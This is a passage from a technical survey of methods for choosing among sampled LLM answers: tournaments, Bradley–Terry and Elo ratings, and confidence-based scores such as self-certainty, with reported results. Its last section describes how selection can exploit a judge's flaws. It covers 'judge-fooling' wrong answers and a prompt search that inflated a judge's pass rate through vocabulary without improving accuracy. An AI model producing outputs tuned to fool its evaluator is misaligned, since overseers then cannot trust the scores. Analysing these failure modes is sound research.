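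With only five random opponents per candidate, the same league is right about 59% of the time. On average, between two and three candidates win all five of their matches, and about 40% of those candidates are wrong. This league takes 384 calls. The knockout with five comparisons per match takes 379 and is right 96% of the time, provided that repeated comparisons are independent. The knockout stops comparing candidates once they lose, so it can give each finalist 30 comparisons, while the league compares the weakest candidate as often as the strongest. The league's advantage is that a good candidate can still win it after one bad matchup, and that comparisons with new opponents can add information even when the judge would repeat its verdict on an old one.

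Chen and colleagues tested the league on GPQA with the same open models as before, using a full round-robin of up to 16 candidates with four comparisons per pair. The accuracy of the mixed pair of models rose from 45% with one candidate to 53% with 16. On the same candidates, the league was sometimes a little better than the knockout and sometimes a little worse. With 16 candidates, the league needed 480 comparisons, four for each of the 120 pairs, while a knockout with K = 4 needed 60.

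They then tried fewer opponents. Accuracy rose with the number of opponents but levelled off at four or five per candidate, close to the level of the full round-robin with 15. On many real questions, unlike in the example above, the judge is probably either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so a few opponents are enough to show which. As with the knockout, the result at the largest N comes from a single run.

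### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings

A win rate ignores who the opponents were. This doesn't matter in a full round-robin, but with four or five random opponents, one candidate may draw mostly strong answers and another mostly weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, corrects for this. If candidates i and j have strengths s_i and s_j, it predicts that i beats j with probability

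P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j))).

A program fits the model by maximum likelihood, searching for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the model's predictions.

Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 9 of 10, and A never meets C. Ranking by win rate puts B first, with 13 wins in 20 (65%) to A's 6 in 10 (60%), because B also played C, a weak opponent. The Bradley–Terry fit sets s_A - s_B = ln(6/4) = 0.41 and s_B - s_C = ln(9/1) = 2.20, which puts A first and predicts that A would beat C 93% of the time.

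When every candidate has played every other equally often, Bradley–Terry and counting wins always give the same order. In the best fit, each candidate's predicted wins equal its actual wins. With identical schedules, a stronger candidate has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual ones. Bradley–Terry therefore doesn't select the correct answer in Chen and colleagues' second example, because B has the most wins in a full round-robin and so the greatest strength.

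Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same model but update after every match. If A has rating R_A and B has R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating becomes R_A + c(S_A - E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and c is a fixed step size. B loses whatever A gains. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals about 174 Elo points.

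The order of the matches affects the ratings. If A and B both start at 1200 with c = 32 and A wins the first match, their ratings become 1216 and 1184. If B then wins the second, it gains 17.5 points because it was rated lower, so B finishes at 1201.5 and A at 1198.5. With the results in the other order, A would finish ahead. Bradley–Terry uses all the results at once and rates the two as equal.

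Bradley–Terry is therefore the better choice for a fixed pool where each candidate faces a few random opponents. Elo is convenient when new candidates keep arriving, because each result changes only two ratings without refitting, but a new candidate's rating is unreliable until it has played several matches. Both methods assume that a single number per candidate can predict the result of every pairing.

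### OpenDeepThink

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses Bradley–Terry rankings to choose among computer programs and to improve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 solutions to a programming problem, then compares each solution with four random others, in random order. For each comparison it names a winner or a tie and writes one sentence of criticism or praise for each solution. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the pool. The system keeps the top quarter unchanged, discards the bottom quarter, and has the model rewrite the top three quarters using the comments, which brings the pool back to 20. After three such rounds, a final round with ten opponents per solution picks the answer. The process takes about 285 calls per problem, but only eight must run one after another, which takes about 27 minutes.

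Zhou and colleagues prefer Bradley–Terry to win rates because opponents are assigned at random, so some candidates face stronger ones than others. They report no direct comparison of the two methods. Their fit includes a small penalty on large strengths. Without it, a candidate that won all its matches, which could well happen with only four, would get an infinite strength.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 192 competition problems, 73 from the Codeforces website and 119 from a national olympiad training programme. The system never ran the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct. They divided the problems by how often the first 20 solutions passed.

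| Share of problems solved | Easy (53) | Medium (75) | Hard (64) | All (192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution | 100% | 76% | 11% | 61% |
| Top-ranked solution, initial pool | 100% | 95% | 23% | 72% |
| Top-ranked solution, after three rounds | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |
| At least one correct solution in the initial pool | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

Ranking alone was enough for the medium problems. On the hard ones, it doubled the accuracy of a random pick but failed to choose a correct solution for more than half of the problems whose initial pool contained one. Rewriting helped more on these, raising the share of correct solutions in the pool from 11% to 36%, and the final selection added another 14 points.

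The comments mattered mainly when they were negative. In a separate test on 500 solutions, rewriting each solution once with comments from four comparisons fixed 74 of the 306 wrong solutions and broke 6 of the 194 correct ones. Rewriting without comments fixed 48 and broke 4. With the same settings, the system also improved two other Gemini models, but it rarely solved problems that a model had failed in all of its first 20 attempts.

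Zhou and colleagues also convert the Codeforces results into a contestant's rating, which rises by 405 points, from 2851 to 3256. The final rating is uncertain because the final system solved 96% of those 73 problems, so the estimate depends on about three failures. Its confidence interval runs from 3049 to 3655.

#### Comparing against judging alone

The paper's most direct test of pairwise judging used 500 pairs of solutions to the olympiad problems, each with one correct program and one incorrect. When the model compared the two programs, it chose the correct one in 86.2% of pairs. When it judged each program alone, it got both verdicts right in 59.2% of pairs, accepting 96.4% of the correct programs but rejecting only 62.2% of the incorrect ones.

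These two figures measure different things. A judge that accepts both programs has made a mistake, but a selection rule could still break the tie at random and be right half the time. The reported percentages imply that the model gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of pairs. If those ties were broken at random, separate judging would pick the correct program about 79% of the time, and the advantage of comparison for choosing programs would be 7 points rather than 27.

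The tests on whole pools are also less clear than they first appear. Selection using 14 separate verdicts on each initial solution solved 26% of the hard problems. Zhou and colleagues compared this with 50% for the full system, but the full system had improved its pool. On the same initial pool, the Bradley–Terry ranking reached 23%, with only 40 comparisons instead of 280 verdicts. In a closer match, the model revised each solution six times without seeing the others and then gave each one eight separate verdicts. The two pools were then similar in quality, with 33% correct solutions against 36%, and the total number of calls was nearly equal. This alternative solved 41% of the hard problems against the full system's 50%, a difference of about six problems.

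#### Aggregation on its own

Zhou and colleagues studied ranking without rewriting on 10 hard problems, where between 5% and 20% of solutions were correct. For each problem, the model wrote 40 solutions and compared all 780 pairs. They then used the stored verdicts to simulate smaller tournaments, with 500 trials per setting, to see how best to divide a fixed number of calls between writing and comparing.

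For 120 calls, the best division was 20 candidates with ten opponents each. The best pool size grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the budget, so a larger budget should go towards both more candidates and more opponents for each. With 240 calls, that would mean about 30 candidates with about 14 opponents each. These results come from only ten problems, and the best division may be different for easier ones. But ten comparisons per candidate is not far from the 16 to 20 at which Chen and colleagues' league levelled off (four or five opponents, with four comparisons each).

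#### Where it made answers worse

On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, the system's top-ranked answer was correct 58.5% of the time at the start and 54.3% after two rounds, while majority voting on the same pools improved by 3.1 points. The system improved in mathematics, biology and physics, but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences and from 70% to 40% on a group of miscellaneous questions.

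Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection amplifies noise where the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The results fit that explanation, but the fall in the humanities and social sciences amounts to only two questions out of eight.

### The tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

Scientific hypotheses, unlike programs and exam questions, usually can't be checked quickly against a right answer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that runs an Elo tournament between them. Given a research goal, agents based on the Gemini 2.0 models propose, review and rank hypotheses.

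Each new hypothesis starts at 1200 points. The system prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses and matches involving new or highly rated ones, so newcomers soon get a meaningful rating. In matches between top-ranked hypotheses, the judge simulates a debate over several turns before deciding, while lower-ranked ones get a single comparison. An agent also writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones, and these compete like any other. Elo suits this design because the pool keeps growing.

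Gottweis and colleagues report that debate ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison prompt and reduced the judge's bias towards one position.

There is less evidence on whether the ratings track quality. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals written by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses eventually rated higher than the experts' own best guesses and other models' answers. But the system's own judge produced the ratings in both tests, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. One agent also summarises patterns in past debates for the agents that write new hypotheses. The ratings could therefore have risen because the hypotheses improved or because they became better suited to the judge.

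For 11 of these goals, human experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, and Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. However, its average rank was 2.36, and a system that the experts found no better or worse than the rest would average 2.5, a difference too small to establish with 11 goals.

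Laboratory results are harder evidence, but they provide little information about the ranking itself. Oncologists chose five drugs from the 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a type of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. Nobody tested low-ranked suggestions for comparison. The top-ranked hypothesis about how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published. This is one success, on a question the researchers chose because they knew the answer.

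### Preferences that go round in circles

Bradley–Terry and Elo both place candidates on a single scale. If A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, both models predict that A will beat C even more often. But a judge can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences. If each preference holds 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three candidates the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each candidate in every match.

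Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences form a cycle. They had a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction in pairs, using the open-ended instructions of AlpacaEval, a public test set. To reduce position bias, they averaged the judge's preferences over both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced a cycle, and the highest rate came from three models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, hardly better than the 25% expected from a judge that decided every pair by coin flip.

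Position bias caused some of the cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the answers changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles also occurred on instructions where order changed none of the preferences, so some came from the judge's criteria. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are similar in quality, the judge may weigh different criteria in different pairs, which can produce cycles as in rock-paper-scissors.

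In these tests, judges produced more cycles when the prompt asked them to reason before their verdict or allowed ties, though reasoning also reduced position bias. These features are common in tournament prompts, and Chen and colleagues' prompt has both. The gap between the two older judges that Xu and colleagues tested suggests that stronger judges produce fewer cycles, but the study does not cover current models.

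A cycle among three wrong answers doesn't hurt selection if a correct answer beats all of them. But if a cycle contains both correct and wrong answers, at least one wrong answer in it must beat a correct one, so the knockout's assumption fails on that question. The winner of a knockout can then depend on the draw, whereas a league can still separate the candidates by their records against the rest of the pool. The AlpacaEval instructions have no single right answer, so the measured rates don't show how often cycles mix correct and wrong answers.

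Xu and colleagues found that cycles did little harm when ranking whole models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no cycles between models remained after averaging over all instructions. A round-robin with a Bradley–Terry fit also matched human rankings better than comparing every model with one fixed opponent, with a rank correlation of 96.4% against 95.0% after adjusting for answer length. Much of this stability probably comes from averaging over hundreds of instructions, which lets occasional cycles cancel out. A tournament between answers to a single question can't average out cycles in this way.

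## The case for trusting the generator's own confidence

Confidence-based selection can avoid the extra model calls a tournament needs to compare answers, because it uses probabilities the generator has already computed.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) argues for scoring answers by the generator's own confidence. Besides being open to exploitation, reward models are expensive to train and often need as many parameters as the generator itself. A score computed from the generator's own probabilities needs no reward model, which could be exploited or fail on unfamiliar answers. Unlike majority voting, it also works for essays and programs. The method is still best-of-n with one score per answer, but the score comes from the generator instead of a reward model.

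### Scores based on probabilities

The simplest scores use the probabilities of the tokens that the generator actually wrote. For an answer y_1, ..., y_n to a question x,

average log-probability = (1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x, y_<i),

where y_<i means all the tokens before y_i, and log is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is exp(-average log-probability), so the answer with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest average log-probability. If every token in an answer had probability 0.5, its perplexity is 2.

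Other scores use the whole distribution at each step, including tokens the generator did not write. If the vocabulary has V tokens and token j has probability p_j, then

entropy = -Σ p_j log p_j,

self-certainty = -(1/V) Σ log(V · p_j).

Low entropy in the generator's distribution over tokens means high confidence. Kang and colleagues introduced self-certainty, the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the generator's. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the generator's distribution moves away from uniform. With either measure, an answer's score is the average over its steps.

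The table gives the scores for three possible distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Log-probability of the top token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | -0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | -0.71 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | -0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Self-certainty is about three times as high in the second row, where the generator splits nearly all the probability between two tokens, as in the third, where it clearly favours one. This happens because self-certainty gives every token the same weight, 1/V. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the score depends mostly on how unlikely the rejected tokens are.

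Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly affect it. It ranks these three rows in the same order as self-certainty does, but the two scores can rank other distributions differently. Suppose two tokens have almost exactly half the probability each, and the other two have one chance in a million each. Self-certainty is then 5.87, far above the 2.08 of the first row, where one token had 97%. Entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.17 for the first row, so by entropy the first row is more confident.

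The effect is stronger with real vocabularies, which can have more than 100,000 tokens. If one token has probability 0.99 and 99,999 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, self-certainty is 4.605. It is also 4.605 if two tokens have 0.495 each and the rest share 0.01 equally. The score measures how little probability the generator leaves for the rest of the vocabulary, and it barely depends on whether one token or two are likely. This may often be harmless, since an even split between "so" and "thus" is no sign of a mistake. But an even split between a plus and a minus sign could be, and self-certainty is about the same in both cases.

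Kang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to use the score. They prove that a small training step that makes a chosen token more likely raises self-certainty at that position exactly when the token's probability is above Σ p_j². In the third row of the table this sum is 0.52, so training on the top token raises self-certainty and training on any other token lowers it at first. They conclude that ordinary training, which makes desired tokens more likely, also tends to raise self-certainty. But the condition depends only on the token probabilities, so training on a wrong token that the generator already favoured would also raise the score.

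### Scores for part of an answer

An average over a whole answer can hide a passage where the reasoning breaks down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, propose scores that look at parts of an answer, in a method they call DeepConf. They define token confidence at step i as

C_i = -(1/k) Σ log P_i(j),

where the sum covers only the k most probable tokens. If k is the whole vocabulary, this equals self-certainty plus the constant log V. With a small k it can rank distributions differently. For k = 2, the three distributions in the table score 2.32, 0.71 and 1.33, so the even split now comes last.

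Group confidence is the average of C_i over a window of consecutive tokens, for example 2,048, and the windows overlap. Lowest-group confidence is the smallest of these averages in an answer. Suppose one answer has a token confidence of 15 for 18,000 tokens and 8 for a single run of 2,000, while another has 14 throughout. The first has the higher average, 14.3, but with windows of 2,000 tokens its lowest-group confidence is 8, compared with 14 for the second. Fu and colleagues also define two other scores, the average of the lowest 10% of windows and the average over the end of the answer.

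Lowest-group confidence lets the system stop generating low-confidence answers early. A minimum can't rise as an answer gets longer, so an answer that drops below a threshold stays below it. The system writes a first batch of complete answers, 16 in the experiments, and sets the threshold from their scores. It then stops any later answer that falls below the threshold and takes a vote among the rest, weighted by confidence. Fu and colleagues report that this saves many tokens without losing accuracy.

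### The self-certainty study

Kang and colleagues tested these ideas mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They sampled 64 responses per question and applied each rule to subsets of 4 to 64. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), LiveBench-Math (a mathematics test released after the model), CRUXEval-O (predicting the output of Python code) and LiveCodeBench (writing programs). On the mathematics problems, they discarded responses if their program could not extract an answer.

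They first compared the confidence scores with each other on LiveBench-Math. With 16 or more samples, the scores that use the whole distribution chose better answers than perplexity. Self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples, while the others levelled off or declined after 16.

Kang and colleagues then compared self-certainty with other ways of choosing. Greedy decoding writes a single answer, taking the most probable token at each step. Universal self-consistency shows the model all the responses and asks it to pick the most consistent one. The final version of the paper, revised in October 2025 for the NeurIPS conference, also includes two reward models on some of the tests. The outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and the process reward model scores each step. The table shows accuracy with the largest pools.

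| Selection rule | LiveBench-Math (N = 32) | GSM8K (N = 64) | MATH (N = 64) | CRUXEval-O (N = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (one answer) | 12.2% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 39.9% |
| First response with an extractable answer | 17.7% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Perplexity | 18.3% | 87.8% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Universal self-consistency | not reported | 85.7% | not reported | 41.3% |
| Self-certainty | 22.0% | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
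| Majority voting | 26.3% | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Outcome reward model | not reported | 89.9% | not reported | 39.6% |
| Process reward model | not reported | 95.2% | not reported | 48.6% |

Self-certainty beat greedy decoding and perplexity on all four tests, and its accuracy rose with the number of samples on each. With 8 samples, it was within a quarter of a point of universal self-consistency on the three mathematics tests. With 64, universal self-consistency had lost accuracy on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O, and on the other two tests many of its prompts, which combine all the samples, were too long for the model.

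The reward models' results only partly support the argument against them. On CRUXEval-O, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell from 42.0% with 8 samples to 39.6% with 64, below the accuracy of taking the first response with an answer. Choosing by confidence is supposed to avoid this failure. But the process reward model beat self-certainty on both tests where Kang and colleagues compared them, by about 6 points on GSM8K.

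Kang and colleagues also report that self-certainty alone did worse than majority voting on mathematics problems with clear answers, by nearly 7 points on MATH. Voting also did better on CRUXEval-O, so the case for using self-certainty alone is strongest where there are no matching answers to count.

Discarding responses without an answer also affected the comparison. On one difficulty level of MATH, Kang and colleagues found that responses without an answer had higher confidence, as measured by perplexity, than responses with one. Such responses often repeat themselves or stop early, and repeated text is easy to predict. Their self-certainty scores were low. The selection tests on mathematics problems excluded these responses, which prevented perplexity's worst mistakes. On LiveBench-Math, taking the first response with an answer was 5.4 points better than greedy decoding, so more than half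 of self-certainty's 9.8-point lead over greedy decoding was achievable without a confidence score.

Most of the other scores also rose with the length of the response, while self-certainty hardly did. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that a model could not raise its self-certainty by adding empty reasoning. They measured the relationship with length on ordinary samples from a model that had not been trained to score highly on self-certainty.

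One of their examples shows how an average score can still reflect an early mistake. Two responses tried to solve x² - 12x + 16 = 0. One wrongly factored it as (x - 4)(x - 4), and the other used the quadratic formula correctly. Self-certainty averaged 14.49 for the wrong response and 17.02 for the right one, partly because the steps after the mistake also had lower scores. The wrong response had slightly better perplexity.

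On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty with 64 samples solved 21.9% of problems, against 19.1% for greedy decoding. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the figures were 55.4% and 52.1%. Most of the gain came from the first 8 samples, and the next 56 added only 0.7 points for each model. A perfect selector would have solved far more problems from the Llama samples.

Kang and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a single run on medium-difficulty MATH problems. With 64 samples, self-certainty reached 84.1% accuracy and majority voting reached 87.6%.

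### Borda voting

Votes and confidence carry different information, so a rule can use both. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to help. Correct answers tend to agree while errors scatter, so a vote can cancel out errors, but a rule that picks a single response by its score can't. The paper also reports that selection by a different score, computed from the generator's internal representations, got worse as the pool of sampled answers grew.

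Kang and colleagues combine the two with a method based on the Borda count, a voting system in which candidates earn points according to rank. They sort the N responses by self-certainty, and the response with rank r then casts

v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p

votes for its final answer. With p = 0 every response has one vote, which is majority voting. As p grows, the most confident response dominates.

In the paper's example, six responses answer a problem about the price of 16 glasses, whose correct answer is 64 dollars. From most to least self-certain, they give 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Selection by self-certainty alone returns 12.5, and majority voting returns 50. With p = 1, the responses cast 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in that order, so 64 wins with 9 votes.

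| p | Votes for 12.5 | Votes for 64 | Votes for 50 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | 12.5 |

The correct answer wins only if p is between about 0.5 and 2.5. Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for up to 16 samples and p = 1.2 for 32 or more, so their rule of thumb would select a wrong answer in this example. They recommend choosing p using a few hundred labelled questions from the task.

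With the suggested values, Borda voting beat majority voting in seven of the eight combinations of test and pool size, by just under half a point on average. On MATH with 64 samples it reached 64.1%, against 63.4% for majority voting, but with p = 2 it fell to 60.0%. How the scores are combined also matters. Adding up the self-certainty of all responses with the same answer reached 63.5%, about as good as voting. Averaging it reached only 46.9% with 8 samples and 32.9% with 64, because an answer that appears once with a high score beats one that appears many times with slightly lower scores.

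### Confidence-informed self-consistency

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weight votes by the confidence scores themselves instead of their ranks. If response i has confidence c_i, its vote has weight

exp(c_i / T) / Σ exp(c_j / T),

and the answer with the largest total wins. The temperature T plays the role of p. A very large T gives majority voting, and a T close to zero selects the single most confident response. Because the weights depend on the size of the gaps between scores, T needs tuning for each model and type of score. The researchers used a tenth of their questions for this, so the method trains no scorer but does need some questions with known answers.

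Weighting the votes can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the generator is right 60% of the time. Majority voting needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If each correct response counted double, nine samples would be enough.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four measures of confidence on nine open models and four datasets. The first is the probability of the response, adjusted for length, which requires no extra model call. The other three come from asking the model about its own response. The model can say whether the response is correct, rate its confidence from 0 to 100, or answer a yes-or-no question. The score for the yes-or-no question, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "yes".

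| Confidence score | Calibration error | Pairs ordered correctly | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column shows how many fewer samples a weighted vote with a budget of 10 needed than a majority vote of equal accuracy. With P(True), 10 weighted samples were as good as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. With the same number of samples, the weighted vote was only about 1% more accurate in relative terms. Majority voting improves slowly at that budget, so a small gain in accuracy can replace many samples.

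The best-calibrated score saved the fewest samples. A score is well calibrated if, for example, responses with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every response to an easy question and 0.05 for every response to a hard one is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among responses to the same question, an extreme case of what Landesberg found in a judge's scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measure how often a correct response scores higher than a wrong one to the same question, where guessing gives 50%. The four scores rank in the same order on this measure, shown in the third column, as they do on savings.

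Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty fell as MATH problems got harder, for correct and wrong responses alike. So when they plotted scores from many questions together, part of the separation between correct and wrong responses must have come from differences between the questions.

Response probability, the only score in the table that needs no further prompt, ordered 59% of pairs correctly and saved 31% of samples. P(True) did better, but it requires another prompt asking the generator how good its own answer is.

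Estimates of how many tokens that question uses vary with how it is asked. Taubenfeld and colleagues estimate about 20 extra tokens to read and one to write for each response, because the model continues from text it has already processed. In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) send each response to the model again in a new prompt and report that these calls used 77% of all tokens. Grouping similar responses with the same answer and scoring one from each group reduced the tokens used for scoring by about a third with no loss of accuracy.

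### PiCSAR

Ong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, return to picking a single response, without a vote. Their score adds two log-probabilities:

score = log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x).

Here x is the question, r is the reasoning, y is the final answer, and a is an added instruction to give the final answer based on the reasoning. The first term is the probability of the reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer given the reasoning. Without the instruction, the probability of an answer would also depend on any text that might follow it. Computing the second term takes one more short model call for each response, and a smaller model can handle that call with little loss of accuracy.

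The first term is a sum over tokens, so it favours short reasoning. At an average log-probability of -0.2 per token, 200 tokens give -40 and 400 tokens give -80. The second term is usually much smaller in magnitude, and is fixed at -10 for a response with no answer. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote six responses to each MATH-500 problem, the top-ranked responses averaged 16 sentences and were right 53% of the time, while the lowest-ranked averaged 65 sentences and were right 44% of the time.

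On GPQA-Diamond with 32 samples, the same model scored 33.7% using PiCSAR, 26.7% using majority voting and 26.3% using self-certainty. With the stronger Qwen3-32B and 16 samples, PiCSAR and voting tied at 44.4%. Ong and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on seven datasets with six samples per question, and PiCSAR beat voting in 19 of 21 cases. The largest gains were on the AIME competitions. On AIME 2024, for example, a distilled DeepSeek model scored 61.1% with PiCSAR and 47.8% with voting, a difference of about four of the 30 problems.

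Majority voting may have been a weak baseline in these tests. On AIME 2025, voting over six responses scored lower than the average single response for all three reasoning models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B reached only 50.1% by voting over 32 responses, about the same as greedy decoding, while Kang and colleagues found that voting raised the same model from 49% to 63% on the full MATH test. The two groups may have used different rules for deciding when two answers match. If so, PiCSAR's lead over voting in mathematics is partly an artefact.

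Ong and colleagues also report that, on MATH-500 and GSM8K, PiCSAR matched or beat two highly ranked reward models, one of them from the same Skywork family as a model that Yano and colleagues tested. Self-certainty did less well against the process reward model, but that model was trained specifically for mathematics. The generator's own confidence scores may be competitive with general reward models and still do worse than a specialised one.

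In their analysis of single responses, Llama-3.1-8B was right 71.7% of the time when both terms were above the median and 31.6% of the time when both were below it. These figures pool responses to all the questions, so some of the difference comes from easy questions having more confident responses, which is the weakness that Taubenfeld and colleagues identified.

### Comparing the confidence of rival answers

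Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, combine votes and confidence through pairwise comparisons, without a judge. They compare every response that supports one answer with every response that supports another, and the response with higher confidence wins. An answer's advantage is the share of these comparisons it wins minus the share it loses, averaged over its rivals and weighted by their votes. The answer's score is its vote count times exp(advantage).

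In the example about the glasses, 12.5 wins every comparison and has an advantage of 1. The answer 64 beats 50 and loses to 12.5, so its advantage is 0.5, while 50 loses every comparison and has an advantage of -1. The final scores are 1 × e = 2.72 for 12.5, 2 × e^0.5 = 3.30 for 64 and 3 × e^-1 = 1.10 for 50, so the method returns 64, the correct answer. The method has no exponent or temperature to tune here.

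Hua and colleagues first looked at questions where majority voting chose a wrong answer although the pool contained a correct one. In 70% to 92% of these cases, depending on the model and test, responses with the correct answer usually had lower perplexity than responses with an equally or more popular wrong answer. Confidence therefore contained information that the votes had missed. The figure doesn't show how often the same comparison would overturn a correct vote, but the adjustment raised accuracy by about 2% on average over 33 combinations of model and test.

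Their results also independently check those of Kang and colleagues, using newer models and 32 samples per question. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, selecting by self-certainty alone beat majority voting on three of seven tests, and Borda voting with self-certainty beat it on six. On AIME 2024, selection by perplexity reached 36.0%, self-certainty 60.7%, majority voting 69.5% and Borda voting 73.3%. That test has 30 problems, so Borda voting's lead over majority voting is about one problem, though Borda voting also led in the original study.

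## The case that exploitation only moves to the judge or the confidence score

Tournaments and confidence scores remove the reward model but still pick the top-ranked answer from the pool. The argument against both is that picking this way will exploit errors in the judge or the confidence score instead.

### The argument step by step

Any rule that returns the top-ranked candidate optimizes whatever produces the ranking, which in a tournament is the judge's preference. Guan and Du demonstrated this deliberately by adding a sixth judge that favoured concise solutions and had three votes. The candidate pools stayed the same, but the winning solutions on AIME became 13% shorter on average for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2, while accuracy fell by at most three problems. In a chess task, a judge that favoured aggressive play raised the number of checks among the winning moves by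 36% and the number of captures by 42%. Guan and Du present this as a benefit because users can ask for the kind of answer they like, but a preference that nobody asked for would change the winners in the same way.

Using a judge's rankings can also lower accuracy. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compares selection rules on 81,390 fixed pools of eight answers. Rules that combined votes with a judge's rankings did much better than majority voting overall, because they picked correct answers that were in the minority. But on questions where most of the answers were correct, using the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

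Some of a judge's errors are systematic, so they can consistently favor answers with certain features. Wahi reports that an automatic prompt search raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. That search revised a prompt instead of choosing among samples, but a sample that happened to use the same vocabulary would presumably benefit too.

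A larger pool of sampled answers is more likely to contain one that exploits a flaw in the judge or the confidence score, just as it is more likely to contain a correct one.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, reports that judges were less accurate at picking out a verified run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. This fits the argument, but some drop would occur even without exploitation. If each flawed run independently has a 20% chance of scoring higher than the verified one, the verified run beats a single alternative 80% of the time, all of four 41% of the time and all of seven 21% of the time.

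The number of samples at which quality starts to fall depends on which answers the ranking overrates. Wahi works through an exact example with five possible outputs, the best of which has a true quality of 0.9. One scorer overrates two poor outputs that the generator writes only 4% of the time. Average quality rises from 0.31 with one sample to 0.68 with eight, then falls towards 0.10 as more are added. By about 90 samples, best-of-n does worse than a single sample. Another scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so quality falls from the start.

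### What the tournament theorems exclude

The knockout's guarantee assumes that the judge, given any pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, picks the correct one more than half the time. This assumption fails for a question if the generator can ever produce a judge-fooling answer, which is a wrong answer that the judge prefers to correct ones more than half the time. The theorem therefore does not show that a tournament can defeat such answers.

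The league's guarantee can also fail if a single wrong answer has an unusually high win rate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose that a generator's answers to a question are 30% correct, 69% ordinary wrong and 1% judge-fooling. In a single comparison, the judge picks a correct answer over an ordinary wrong one with probability 0.8, and a judge-fooling answer over either other type with probability 0.9. The sampled answers go through a knockout tournament with one comparison per match.

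Let c, w and f be the shares of the three types among the candidates entering a round. The shares among the winners are

c' = c² + 2cw · 0.8 + 2cf · 0.1,

f' = f² + 2f(1 - f) · 0.9,

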